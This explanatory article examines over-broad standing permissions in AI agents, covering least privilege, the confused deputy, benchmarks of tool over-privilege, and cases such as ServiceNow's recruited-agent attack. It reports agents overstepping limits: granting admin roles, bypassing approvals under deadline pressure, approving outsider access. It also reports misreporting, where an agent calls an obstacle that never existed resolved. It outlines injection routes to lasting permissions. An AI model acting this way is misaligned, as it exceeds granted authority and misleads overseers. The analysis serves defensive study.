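# Over-broad standing permissions in AI agents and how to detect them

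## What a standing permission is and when it is too broad

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It may search a mailbox, change a file, start a server or send a payment, and it needs permission for each action from whoever controls the resource involved. Computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for permissions in the 1960s and 1970s, when many users first shared one machine. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it, and a principal as the entity, human or program, that receives permissions and is accountable for their use.

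A standing permission stays in force until someone revokes it, whether or not a task needs it. A just-in-time permission covers one task and lapses when the task or a short period ends. Agents often hold standing permissions because their owners cannot predict what they will ask the agents to do next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a single set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires. For example, an agent summarising the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools on that repository, so any other permission it holds during that task is excess.

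### An assistant that handles access requests

Suppose a company has put an agent in charge of access requests. A newly hired analyst files a ticket asking to read the folder of quarterly sales reports. The agent finds her manager in the staff directory, gets the manager's approval, and adds her to the group that may read the folder. The manager is the reviewer, the person or model that decides whether a proposed action may proceed. Adding her to the group is a grant, an act that gives a person, program or agent permission to do something to a resource. The scope of the grant is what it covers, in this case one action (reading), one resource (the folder) and a period (until someone removes her from the group). If a grant involves money, its scope also includes an amount.

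The analyst uses a resource when she opens a report. Her place on the access list is a standing permission, which she has even on days when she opens nothing. The assistant has authority to grant access, which it can have without being able to read any sales reports itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls this position gatekeeping and notes that conventional permission reviews can overlook it. For example, a review of who can open the sales reports would not identify the assistant.

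If the assistant wrongly opens the payroll file, through its own mistake or because someone deceived it, the damage ends with the session. If it wrongly adds an outsider to the payroll group, the outsider can still read the file next year, even after the company has corrected the assistant's instructions or switched it off, and the logs will show each visit as ordinary use by someone on the list. The outsider may also have received authority to grant access and used it to add others, and deleting the outsider's name does not necessarily remove theirs. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a 1974 design that avoids this. Unlike a plain list of names, it gives the recipient a forwarding link instead of the resource itself, and cutting that link cuts off everyone who got access through it.

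A single use can do more harm than a narrow grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives deleting a database and executing a financial trade as examples of actions that no one can undo, whereas someone who notices a bad grant can at least revoke it. Authority to grant is still the most dangerous power, because an agent that may edit its own entry in an access list can give itself any use that the list controls. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that finding out whether a user could ever reach a file means checking whether he has access now, then whether he may change the access list, then whether he may change who may change the list, and so on. The user's effective permissions are everything he can reach now or could obtain through such changes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman later formalised the question and showed, in Parisel's summary, that it is difficult to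 decide in general unless designers restrict the rules by which permissions change.

A chain of permissions can also run from one agent to another. Suppose a marketing agent in the same company can do little except file tickets, which the access assistant reads. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages. Their permissions must also be far enough apart in the company's structure, or sensitive enough, to reach a threshold that the security team sets. If they are, the marketing agent's reach includes the assistant's power over groups. The model is deliberately pessimistic, so a path in it does not prove that the marketing agent could steer the assistant. Parisel applies the method to an illustrative company and does not test it on a real one.

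### Permissions about permissions

If the authority to grant permissions is so powerful, it needs its own limits. Tomašev and colleagues use the term meta-permission for a rule about which permissions an agent may give its delegates. They reason that an agent may be competent to use a permission but not to judge who else should have it, in which case it should consult an outside verifier before passing any permission on. They also propose that an agent delegating part of its task should grant only the permissions that part requires.

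That second rule works for an agent that delegates its own work. It does little for a gatekeeper, which grants people access it does not have itself, so its own permissions don't limit what it can grant. The company has to put that limit in writing. For example, the assistant may add current employees to read-only groups for at most ninety days, and may never add itself.

In the access-list systems known to Miller and colleagues, the power to change one entry generally came with the power to edit the entire list. An assistant whose job is to add readers could then also add editors or remove the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder described a partial remedy in which any change to a list first triggers another step, such as a log entry, a day's delay, or a wait until a second person requests the same change.

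### The same structure in four settings

Cloud providers bundle permissions into roles, which programs can take on. A role is a standing permission because it lasts until an administrator edits or deletes it. It can be mistaken for a just-in-time permission because the credentials a program receives under it usually expire within hours, but the program can take on the role again to get new ones. Authority to grant here means permission to edit roles or attach them to programs. A program that can edit its own role can give itself any permission that a separate limit set by an administrator doesn't block.

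OAuth is the standard behind the consent screen on which a user lets an application read, for example, a calendar. The calendar service issues the application a token, a string that the application presents instead of the user's password. The token's scope lists what the application may do. Access tokens tend to be short-lived, but many applications also receive a second token that lets them fetch new ones until it expires or someone revokes it. The user grants access by pressing a button, and in a company an administrator can often do this for the entire staff.

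A coding agent on a programmer's machine typically asks for approval before it runs a risky command. A programmer who tires of approving commands can save an allow rule, a line in a settings file that lets every command matching a pattern run without approval. The rule stays in effect after the work that prompted it is done. Anyone who can edit the settings file can grant such permissions, including the agent itself if it is allowed to edit that file.

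On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the owner of a digital token can approve a program to withdraw up to a stated amount from the owner's wallet. Under the common token standard, this approval has no expiry date and lasts until the program has withdrawn the full amount or the owner resets it. Some applications request an unlimited amount so that the owner doesn't have to approve again. Whoever can sign with the wallet's key, which may be an agent, can grant an approval. Revoking it is a poor remedy because that does not recover money already withdrawn.

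### Granted, needed, used

Let G be the set of permissions an agent holds, N the set that its authorised task needs, and U the set it has used so far. The excess is then

G − N,

that is, everything in G that is not in N. A grant is over-broad when its scope exceeds what the authorised task needs, so that it adds something to this set. The opposite fault, N − G, is a shortage, and an agent with a shortage cannot finish its work.

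In this example, the access assistant described earlier has ten permissions. The table shows which ones its job needs and which ones it used during one month.

| Permission in G | In N? | In U? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read access-request tickets | yes | yes |
| 2. Reply to tickets | yes | yes |
| 3. Look up staff in the directory | yes | yes |
| 4. Read the company's access policy | yes | yes |
| 5. Add people to read-only groups | yes | yes |
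| 6. Remove people from read-only groups when they leave | yes | no |
| 7. Open the documents in the folders | no | yes |
| 8. Add people to groups that can edit documents | no | no |
| 9. Create administrator accounts | no | no |
| 10. Change its own permissions | no | no |

The excess G − N consists of permissions 7 to 10. An auditor who cannot see the middle column might treat unused permissions as the excess and compute G − U instead, which gives 6, 8, 9 and 10. This wrongly flags permission 6, which the job needs but the assistant did not use because nobody left the company that month. It also misses permission 7, which the assistant used to open documents and see what a folder held, although the ticket already named the folder. If every excess permission counts as harmful, this auditor has a false positive rate (the share of legitimate permissions flagged) of one in six and a miss rate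 (the share of harmful permissions let through) of one in four. Precision, the share of flagged permissions that are harmful, is three in four.

Published usage figures have the same gap. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure compares U with G, so it doesn't show how much of the other 99% is surplus and how much someone will need in an emergency.

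Counting also wrongly treats all ten permissions as equal. If the company withdrew permissions 7, 8 and 9 but left 10, the assistant could use 10 to give itself the other three back. G therefore has to contain effective permissions for the subtraction to mean much.

An auditor can read G from the system's settings and U from its logs, but N isn't recorded anywhere and depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent), observes that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. It counts an action as over-privileged if the task can be done without it or if it falls outside the authority the user's prompt gave. An action can help with the task and still exceed what the user authorised, which is called overreach when an agent does it with no attacker involved. N therefore includes only what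 the authorised task needs, not everything that would help.

N also changes with the level of detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a permission can be too broad: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, which object or recipient or amount the agent names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Permission 5 is not too broad at the level of tools, but the analyst's ticket only required adding one person to one group, so the power to add anyone to any read-only group was excessive. Four of the ten permissions are unnecessary for the whole job, and parts of nearly all ten are unnecessary for a single ticket.

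Experimenters avoid this difficulty by setting N themselves. For instance, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) assigns each task a "sufficient-authority envelope" and penalises an agent only for what it does beyond it. A company has no ready-made envelope, so every detector has to estimate N from past use or from the wording of the task, and errors in that estimate lead to errors in what it flags. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

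### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In the notation above, G should equal N. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies mostly settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. Agents remove this obstacle, it argues, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to scope permissions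 to the current task and not to an agent's persistent identity. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse, but would insist on just-in-time permissions in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. Their position seems more workable as long as estimates of N are rough, since an estimate that is too tight stops legitimate work, and on a harmless task that may do more harm than the excess permissions would have. Authority to grant permissions would rarely qualify as a standing permission under their approach.

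Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone with the right to enter. Unix file access works this way. A program names the file it wants without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Likewise, when an agent runs under an employee's login, every command it issues can use any of the employee's permissions.

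*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of what can go wrong. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because it had permission, and the billing records were lost. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own permission to do something for a user who has no right to do it.

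Hardy finds no faulty line of code in the compiler, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. The licence was over-broad, since the compiler needed to write one file and could write to a whole directory. A licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records, but Hardy points out that the user could still have named the statistics file and overwritten it. Setting G equal to N therefore reduces the damage without removing the confusion, because the compiler has authority from two sources and cannot indicate which it means to use for which file. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one that he did not have.

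Prompt injection causes the same confusion in an agent. Someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, but a language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email or web page as one run of text, with no reliable mark to show which parts carry the user's authority. Tomašev and colleagues call for strict controls in high-stakes fields because of the confused deputy problem, in which outsiders can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them. With the access assistant, the outsider's text would arrive in a ticket, and the assistant would misuse its credentials by granting access.

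## How permissions grow too broad without an attacker

An agent can end up with far more permission than its work needs without anyone deceiving it. Often the people who set it up grant too much because a broad grant takes less effort than a narrow one. The agent can also cause trouble itself by choosing a broad way to do a task when a narrow one is available.

### Defaults that outlive the pilot

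AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for hosting AI agents. Its starter toolkit creates the role that sets a new agent's permissions, and AWS promotes this with the line "One command creates everything you need". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these roles grant permissions across the whole AWS account rather than over individual resources. According to AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit*, an agent with such a role can read the memory of every other agent in the account. When a developer runs the setup command, the agent gets these excess permissions even if nobody at the company chose to grant them.

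Toolkit designers have an understandable reason to make default roles too broad. If the role is too narrow, the agent fails on its first run and the developer notices at once, but a role that is too broad causes no visible trouble. AppSec Labs reports that AWS responded to the findings by adding a note to its documentation that the defaults are "for development and testing only". That leaves the customer to replace the role before launch. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions*, a guide from a vendor with an interest in the problem, warns that this takes deliberate work and that the role otherwise "reflects how the agent was built, not how it should run".

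Teams also create leftover permissions without a toolkit. Vivek Vuppala, a product manager who has worked on several corporate AI products, describes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* how a team may let an agent borrow a shared administrator account to make a demonstration work. Afterwards, nobody has much reason to take the account away, since that might break something. Any permission the agent then grants looks legitimate because it came from an administrator account, and the log doesn't show which employee requested it or whether anyone approved it.

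Settings files for coding agents tend to persist in the same way. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 such files in public code repositories and found that only 31, or about 0.5%, declared any limit on permissions. The comparable share for GitHub Actions, an older system for automating work on code, was 33%. The 0.5% figure is probably too low, because the study describes its search for these limits as fragile and programmers may keep limits in private files that never reach a public repository. It also found that programmers never revised 58% of the agent files after first saving them, and that about a tenth were exact copies of files in other repositories. An omission in one file can therefore last a long time and spread to projects whose owners never considered it.

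### Rights inherited from a user

An agent can get extensive permissions from an employee's login. For example, a developer who wants to build agents on AgentCore can receive a ready-made set of permissions that, according to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, "grants broad permissions". If that developer starts a coding agent under the same login, the coding agent gets those permissions too, even if its task is only to correct a spelling mistake.

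In Help Net Security's interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the head of information security at the data company Immuta, says he first wants to know whether an agent has its own identity or relies on the user's permissions. He objects to the assumption that an agent deserves the same trust as the person using it. An agent may use a permission in ways nobody foresaw when granting it to a human, so he would treat agents as lower-trust identities with fewer rights than their users. But an agent with fewer rights than its user can't do everything the user might reasonably delegate, and someone has to work out which rights to leave out.

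Security teams call the slow version of this problem privilege creep. An employee changes jobs or joins a temporary project, receives new permissions, and keeps the old ones. Scott considers the agent version a different problem, because one agent may work for several employees with different permissions and may create further agents to handle parts of a task. Suppose one agent serves both a payroll clerk and a salesperson under a single identity, so it has access to both payroll and customer files. Unless something checks who is making each request, the salesperson can reach the payroll files through the agent without being given any new permission. Scott thinks permissions should end when the work does, and that possibly needing access again is a poor reason to keep it. His views come from practice, and Help Net Security provides no measurements to support them.

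### "Always allow" rules in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports some of the few published usage figures on this subject. They cover June 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could avoid approval prompts by creating allow rules or by bypassing the checks altogether. The figures have several different denominators.

| Share | Of what | What they had done |
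|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | active users of the command-line version | created a shell allow rule by hand |
| 5% | not spelled out | allowed every shell command |
| 43% | not spelled out | allowed every command to an interpreter, such as Python |
| 62% | "users" | bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | interactive sessions | started with permission checks bypassed |

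An interpreter such as Python runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command allows any Python program, including one that deletes files or edits the agent's own settings. Anthropic calls such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

The 5% and the 43% add up to 48%, but Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether that is a share of all active command-line users or only of those who made a rule. If it is a share of all active command-line users, nearly half of them have a rule that lets any code run, and almost everyone who made a rule made a dangerously broad one. If it is a share of those who made a rule, the figure for all active command-line users is about 24%. Either way the share is large, and Anthropic says it is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

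The 25% is a share of sessions rather than users, so a person who starts ten bypassed sessions a day counts ten times. Unlike an allow rule, a bypass ends with the session, although the user can start the next one in the same mode. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" for only a single harmless command.

Anthropic published these figures to support a new default, called auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, partly because users start approving prompts out of habit. The figures also don't separate people working on valuable systems from those running the agent on a disposable machine, where a broad rule does little harm. I still expect many of the rules to allow more than their owners' tasks need, since a programmer who wants to run one test script doesn't need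 to allow all of Python.

Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but leaves it in the settings file. If the user switches to another mode, the rule applies again, and by then the user may have forgotten it.

### Choosing the broader tool

All of these grants enlarge what an agent may do, but whether it uses the extra permissions depends partly on the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 544 scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the whole job alone, so that an agent never needed a higher-privilege one. In one scenario, a user asks to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit the enrolment through the adviser's system or force it with an administrator's tool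 that ignores the course's rules.

The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues report two measures:

- The over-privileged tool use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool while a sufficient lower-privilege tool was still available.
- The pre-escalation exploration depth is the number of different lower-privilege tools the agent tried before its first higher-privilege one. A depth of zero means it went straight to the broader tool.

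Six of the eleven models had a rate above 30%. The highest was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent called it, and worked the second time. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. Of GPT-5.2's 53 lapses, 5 came before it had tried any lower-privilege tool, 13 came after one had failed, and 35 came after two had failed. Retrying a failed tool would have worked in the latter 48 cases. Other models, including DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed a similar pattern.

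Yang and colleagues conclude that failures substantially increase the use of higher-privilege tools. That seems right for a model like GPT-5.2, but the experiment can't show the size of the effect because it had no comparison in which the narrow tools worked the first time. The overall rates describe agents' behavior during a small outage and would probably be lower when everything works.

The study also groups the scenarios by what made the broader tool excessive. Most models did worst where that tool used administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, two of the most careful models overall, did worst in the 91 scenarios where the broader tool made a lasting change although a temporary one would do, with rates of 6.6% and 16.5%. These scenarios come closest to the choice between a standing and a just-in-time permission.

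Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. A Ministral model trained this way complied with far fewer harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the rate for a Qwen model rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since a request to enroll a student is harmless and gives the model nothing to refuse. Telling the agent to prefer narrow tools lowered the rate, but by less once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed at the choice between narrow and broad tools, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. However, the narrow tools failed once and then worked in both training and the test, so the model may have learned to retry after the first error without learning much about privilege.

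### When the broader tool is easier to use

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, found much higher failure rates without any tool errors. It tested ten models on email, e-commerce and file-system requests. In the first task, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and chose one. The correct choice was the least privileged skill that was enough for the request. In the second, the model received a skill with its full documentation and had to choose the smallest set of low-privilege tools that would do the job within the skill's limits. The models named their choices without acting on them. They did not see how privileged each skill or tool was, and the prompt for the first task had no instruction to prefer narrow skills.

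The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among the ten models.

| Setting | Choosing a skill | Choosing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.0–53.5% | 37.4–66.0% |
| E-commerce | 35.5–56.5% | 53.9–81.0% |
| File system | 37.0–49.0% | 41.2–76.2% |
| All three together | 35.5–52.7% | 45.2–66.6% |

Li and colleagues made the broader tools need less information than the narrow ones, which is a realistic reason to choose them. To count the messages in a mailbox folder, for example, the narrow tool requires the folder name and the account, while a broad one summarises the whole inbox and requires no input. When a request made this convenience matter, models failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of tool choices, compared with 4.5% to 50.9% on plain requests. Wording had a similar effect on the choice of skill. Failure rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when a request made the necessary authority fairly clear,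 but at least 75% for every model when the request suggested a wider scope than the user needed.

The failure rates include empty or unreadable answers, which give nobody excess permission. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate for tool choice (66.6%) but the lowest rate of excessive choices of the ten models (43.8%). About a third of its failures were empty or unreadable answers. The scoring is also strict, because a choice counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the minimum set. A model that adds a harmless look at a folder before moving a file would fail. In e-commerce, no model matched the minimum set on more than 2.2% of requests, which might mean that every model is very bad at this or that the answer key is too demanding. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers and agreed on 96.5% of them. Most of their disagreements were over whether the minimum was one coarse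 tool or several fine ones.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used a broader tool than necessary in under 3% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, according to their breakdown, and made an excessive choice of tools in 56.0% of the FORTIS scenarios. A single figure for how often a model overreaches therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was tested. I don't think either number predicts what the model would do in a particular company.

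Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell an agent where its authority ends. In FORTIS, models exceeded limits that the skill's documentation stated in plain language, and Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model must enforce them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents that actually carried out tasks. Claude Code never went beyond what the user had authorised when the prompt spelled it out. When the researchers removed only that statement, it exceeded its authorisation 17.1% of the time, for example by deleting unrelated files. The results may differ because a limit in the user's own request carries more weight than one in a long document, though the scoring in FORTIS may account for some of the difference.

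Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was matching the statement's wording rather than working out the limits of its task. Matching the wording would offer little protection in ordinary work, where users seldom list everything an agent should leave alone. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey covering their experiment, reports that agents designed to act freely overreached substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) later ran 10,000 trials with four coding agents and five models and found overreach in 19.51% of them. Its scenarios were designed to provoke overreach, so the rate should be lower in everyday tasks.

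### When the agent can grant permissions

Overreach has longer-lasting effects if the agent can grant permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and auto mode blocked the grant because it didn't match the request. If the grant had gone through, whoever received the role could have changed anything in the account for as long as the role lasted. The person who asked might never have noticed, because the billing pages would have opened as expected.

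In an account published in November 2026, Vuppala describes an assistant that his team was testing. Its job was to file access requests for other people to approve. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself by calling the part of the application that controls access. Nobody had told it to do this, and there was no hidden instruction. This is one anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded, but the mistake resembles the ones that Yang and colleagues measured, because the assistant looked for another route when the approved one was temporarily closed.

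Developers treat overreach as a serious fault, even in their newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model tended to exceed the scope of its authority, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

### Why excess alone does not identify an attack

Suppose a company with 1,000 programmers searches their settings for rules that let an agent run any code. If its programmers resemble Anthropic's users, the search will find 240 to 480 people with such a rule. This is a good way to find excess permissions, since most of these rules are probably too broad. But if an attacker planted just one of them, the search's precision for detecting attacks is at most one in 240, or about 0.4%, and the security team would have to investigate hundreds of colleagues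 who only wanted fewer prompts.

An assistant that adds someone to a group because of a deadline can leave the same log entry as one that does so because of an instruction hidden in a ticket. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the entry won't show which request it was working on. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the user asked for, what the agent read before it acted, and who gained access. A tool failure just before the grant would make an innocent explanation more plausible, but an attacker could cause one too.

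The cause of an unauthorised change matters much less when checking it before the grant than when responding after the grant has taken effect. Vuppala argues that an application should refuse the same unauthorised change whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it. After innocent overreach, the company can usually revoke the permission and correct the agent's instructions, but after an attack it also has to find out what else the attacker obtained.

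Permissions that grew too broad without an attacker can also make an attack harder to see. An attacker who gains influence over a coding agent that is already allowed to run any code doesn't need a new permission, so there is no suspicious grant for a detector to find.

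## How an attacker gets an agent to grant permissions

An attacker who wants a lasting permission needs an agent that can grant permissions or reach someone who can.

### From a piece of text to a lasting permission

An outsider could target the assistant that reads access requests and adds people to groups by getting a ticket into its queue with a sentence, worded like an order from the IT department, about adding a certain person to the payroll group. Four things have to happen before the outsider has a lasting permission, and a different check could stop each of them.

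The attacker's text must first reach the agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) lists five routes for such attacks, including messages from a malicious user, results a tool returns, and documents the agent looks up in a reference store. A company can close some routes by restricting who can write what the agent reads, for example by accepting tickets only from signed-in staff, but it can't close them all because an agent that handles requests has to read what other people write.

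For the attack to work, the assistant must next treat the attacker's sentence as an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as the point where data gains the authority of a command. A filter or the model itself can screen incoming material for instructions, but it has to recognise the deception, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through.

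The grant is then valid because the assistant has the authority to make it. The system that controls the payroll group checks whether the assistant may add people, but nothing checks whether anyone entitled to decide wanted this person added. Vuppala proposes in Biometric Update that a separate service make the change, taking the account and level of access from a record of the approval and ignoring what the agent sends. This check works however persuasive the ticket was, because the service never reads it.

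Finally, the grant has to last. An expiry date or a regular review of the group would end it, although by then the outsider may have copied the payroll file.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the harm grows with the authority an agent has when someone deceives it. Narrowing that authority therefore helps even when screening fails. The paper also warns that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause if the company ignores who can influence the agent. Even if the assistant can only give current employees read-only access for ninety days, a false ticket can still lead it to add the wrong employee.

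An attack of this kind can end in four ways, and they leave different traces.

| Outcome | Who receives the new permission | Who appears to have granted it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent grants rights to an outsider | the outsider | the agent, or the user it works for |
| The agent enlarges its own rights | the agent | the agent, or the user it works for |
| The agent recruits a more privileged agent | anyone the second agent can grant rights to | the second agent, or the user it works for |
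| The agent persuades a person to approve | usually the agent | the person |

The attacker's name does not appear in the last column of any row. An investigator who checks only whether the grantor had the authority to make the grant will find that it had that authority.

### Letting an outsider in

An agent that operates a web browser is usually signed in as its user, so a website can't easily tell the two apart. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested how such agents handle consent screens. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarise an update about a billing export, which didn't require granting any permissions. The page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agent went to the consent screen, approved access for a third party's application, and reported that it had resolved the problem.

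The user would therefore have received a positive report about an obstacle that never existed. The website received a valid session and a valid click, neither of which showed that the task was only to read. When the researchers had the service fix in advance what the task authorised, it rejected the approval in all 70 attack runs. This was an easy case because the task authorised nothing. If the task had included connecting one application, the service would also have needed information on which one to connect and with what scope.

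Vuppala argues that the record of an approval means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button. For riskier requests, he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a security key.

Attackers have taken over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. Instagram's owner, Meta, used the tool to help people who were locked out, and it could have a password reset link sent by email. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to strangers, who could set a new password and log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach affected 20,225 people and began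 on 17 April 2026, and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total may be too high, since Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound that may include owners who recovered their own accounts.

Accounts differ on whether anyone fooled the AI. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking the assistant had circulated on Telegram, and quoted a threat researcher who compared it to human support staff who can be talked into giving away access. Meta insists in its letter that the tool worked properly and blames a bug in separate code. That explanation clearly serves Meta's interests, but it is plausible. The attackers could ask for the reset openly, so they didn't need to hide an instruction in a document. Checking the email address would have blocked them whether or not the assistant could be fooled.

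The repair also shows that access granted by an agent can remain after the agent is disabled. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, but this did not reverse the password changes that strangers had already made. Meta also had to cancel the outstanding reset links, force every account that might be affected through a security check, and tell the owners to reset their passwords.

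### Asking the user for more

To stop a coding agent from expanding its own permissions, developers often run it inside a separate program that asks the user before allowing any action outside the current limits. An attacker then needs the user's consent, which the agent can help obtain.

*From Approval to Abuse* (2026) studies how an attacker can use text in a code repository to get a coding agent to request excessive permissions. The agent bases its requests partly on what it reads in the repository, so an attacker who can put text there may influence what it asks for. While working on a harmless task for the user, the agent asks for a reusable permission that covers more than the task needs. If the user agrees, the agent keeps that broad permission, and the attacker can try to exploit the excess later in the same session or in another one.

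A permission granted this way is particularly hard to detect afterwards because an authorized user approved it. The resulting line in the settings file could be identical to one that a programmer wrote to avoid being interrupted. A useful check would have to happen when the agent asks for permission. It would compare the scope of the request with the task and offer a permission for the single action instead. Showing the user a prompt adds little if its wording comes from an agent that an attacker has influenced.

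### ServiceNow and the recruited agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle help-desk tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, published tests in which a user with very few permissions got these agents to act with an administrator's permissions. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, ran the tests on a system he had set up himself. His account includes no evidence that criminals had used the method.

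Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and put misleading text in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. This agent normally read and categorised tickets, but it could get help from a second agent, which could read, create and change records. The agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user.

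The agents could do this because they ran with the administrator's permissions. Unless a company configures them differently, Now Assist agents use the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, and the administrator had started this one. The user who wrote the text had no such permissions, and the access rules had correctly stopped that user from opening the confidential ticket directly. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, but here the first agent didn't need the dangerous tool itself because it could use it through another agent.

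Three default settings made the borrowing possible:

- The default language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another to help with a task.
- Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team.
- Each published agent was discoverable by the others on its team.

An administrator who added a harmless ticket-reading agent and a powerful record-keeping agent to one channel connected them by default, perhaps without realising it. Costello writes that the attacks work only if the agents' tools run without supervision. In supervised mode, the user sees each action before it happens and can stop it. He recommends that mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, and he recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams.

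ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed that these were deliberate design choices. Costello partly agrees, and The Hacker News quotes him as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options.

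None of the settings ServiceNow defended compares an agent's action with the user's request. ServiceNow's reply describes the settings fairly, since agents are supposed to find each other and an agent working for an administrator is supposed to have that administrator's access. But the administrator in the test had asked for help with a ticket and never asked to appoint another administrator. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout, and it didn't stop the attack either.

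AppOmni profits from alarm about such settings, and Costello's article ends by recommending its monitoring product. He gives no success rate and few details of the test that ended with the administrator role, so the test shows that the outcome is possible but provides little evidence of how likely it is. He sensibly recommends comparing an agent's original task with the tools it then used. A task about categorising a ticket that ends in a change of role should stand out.

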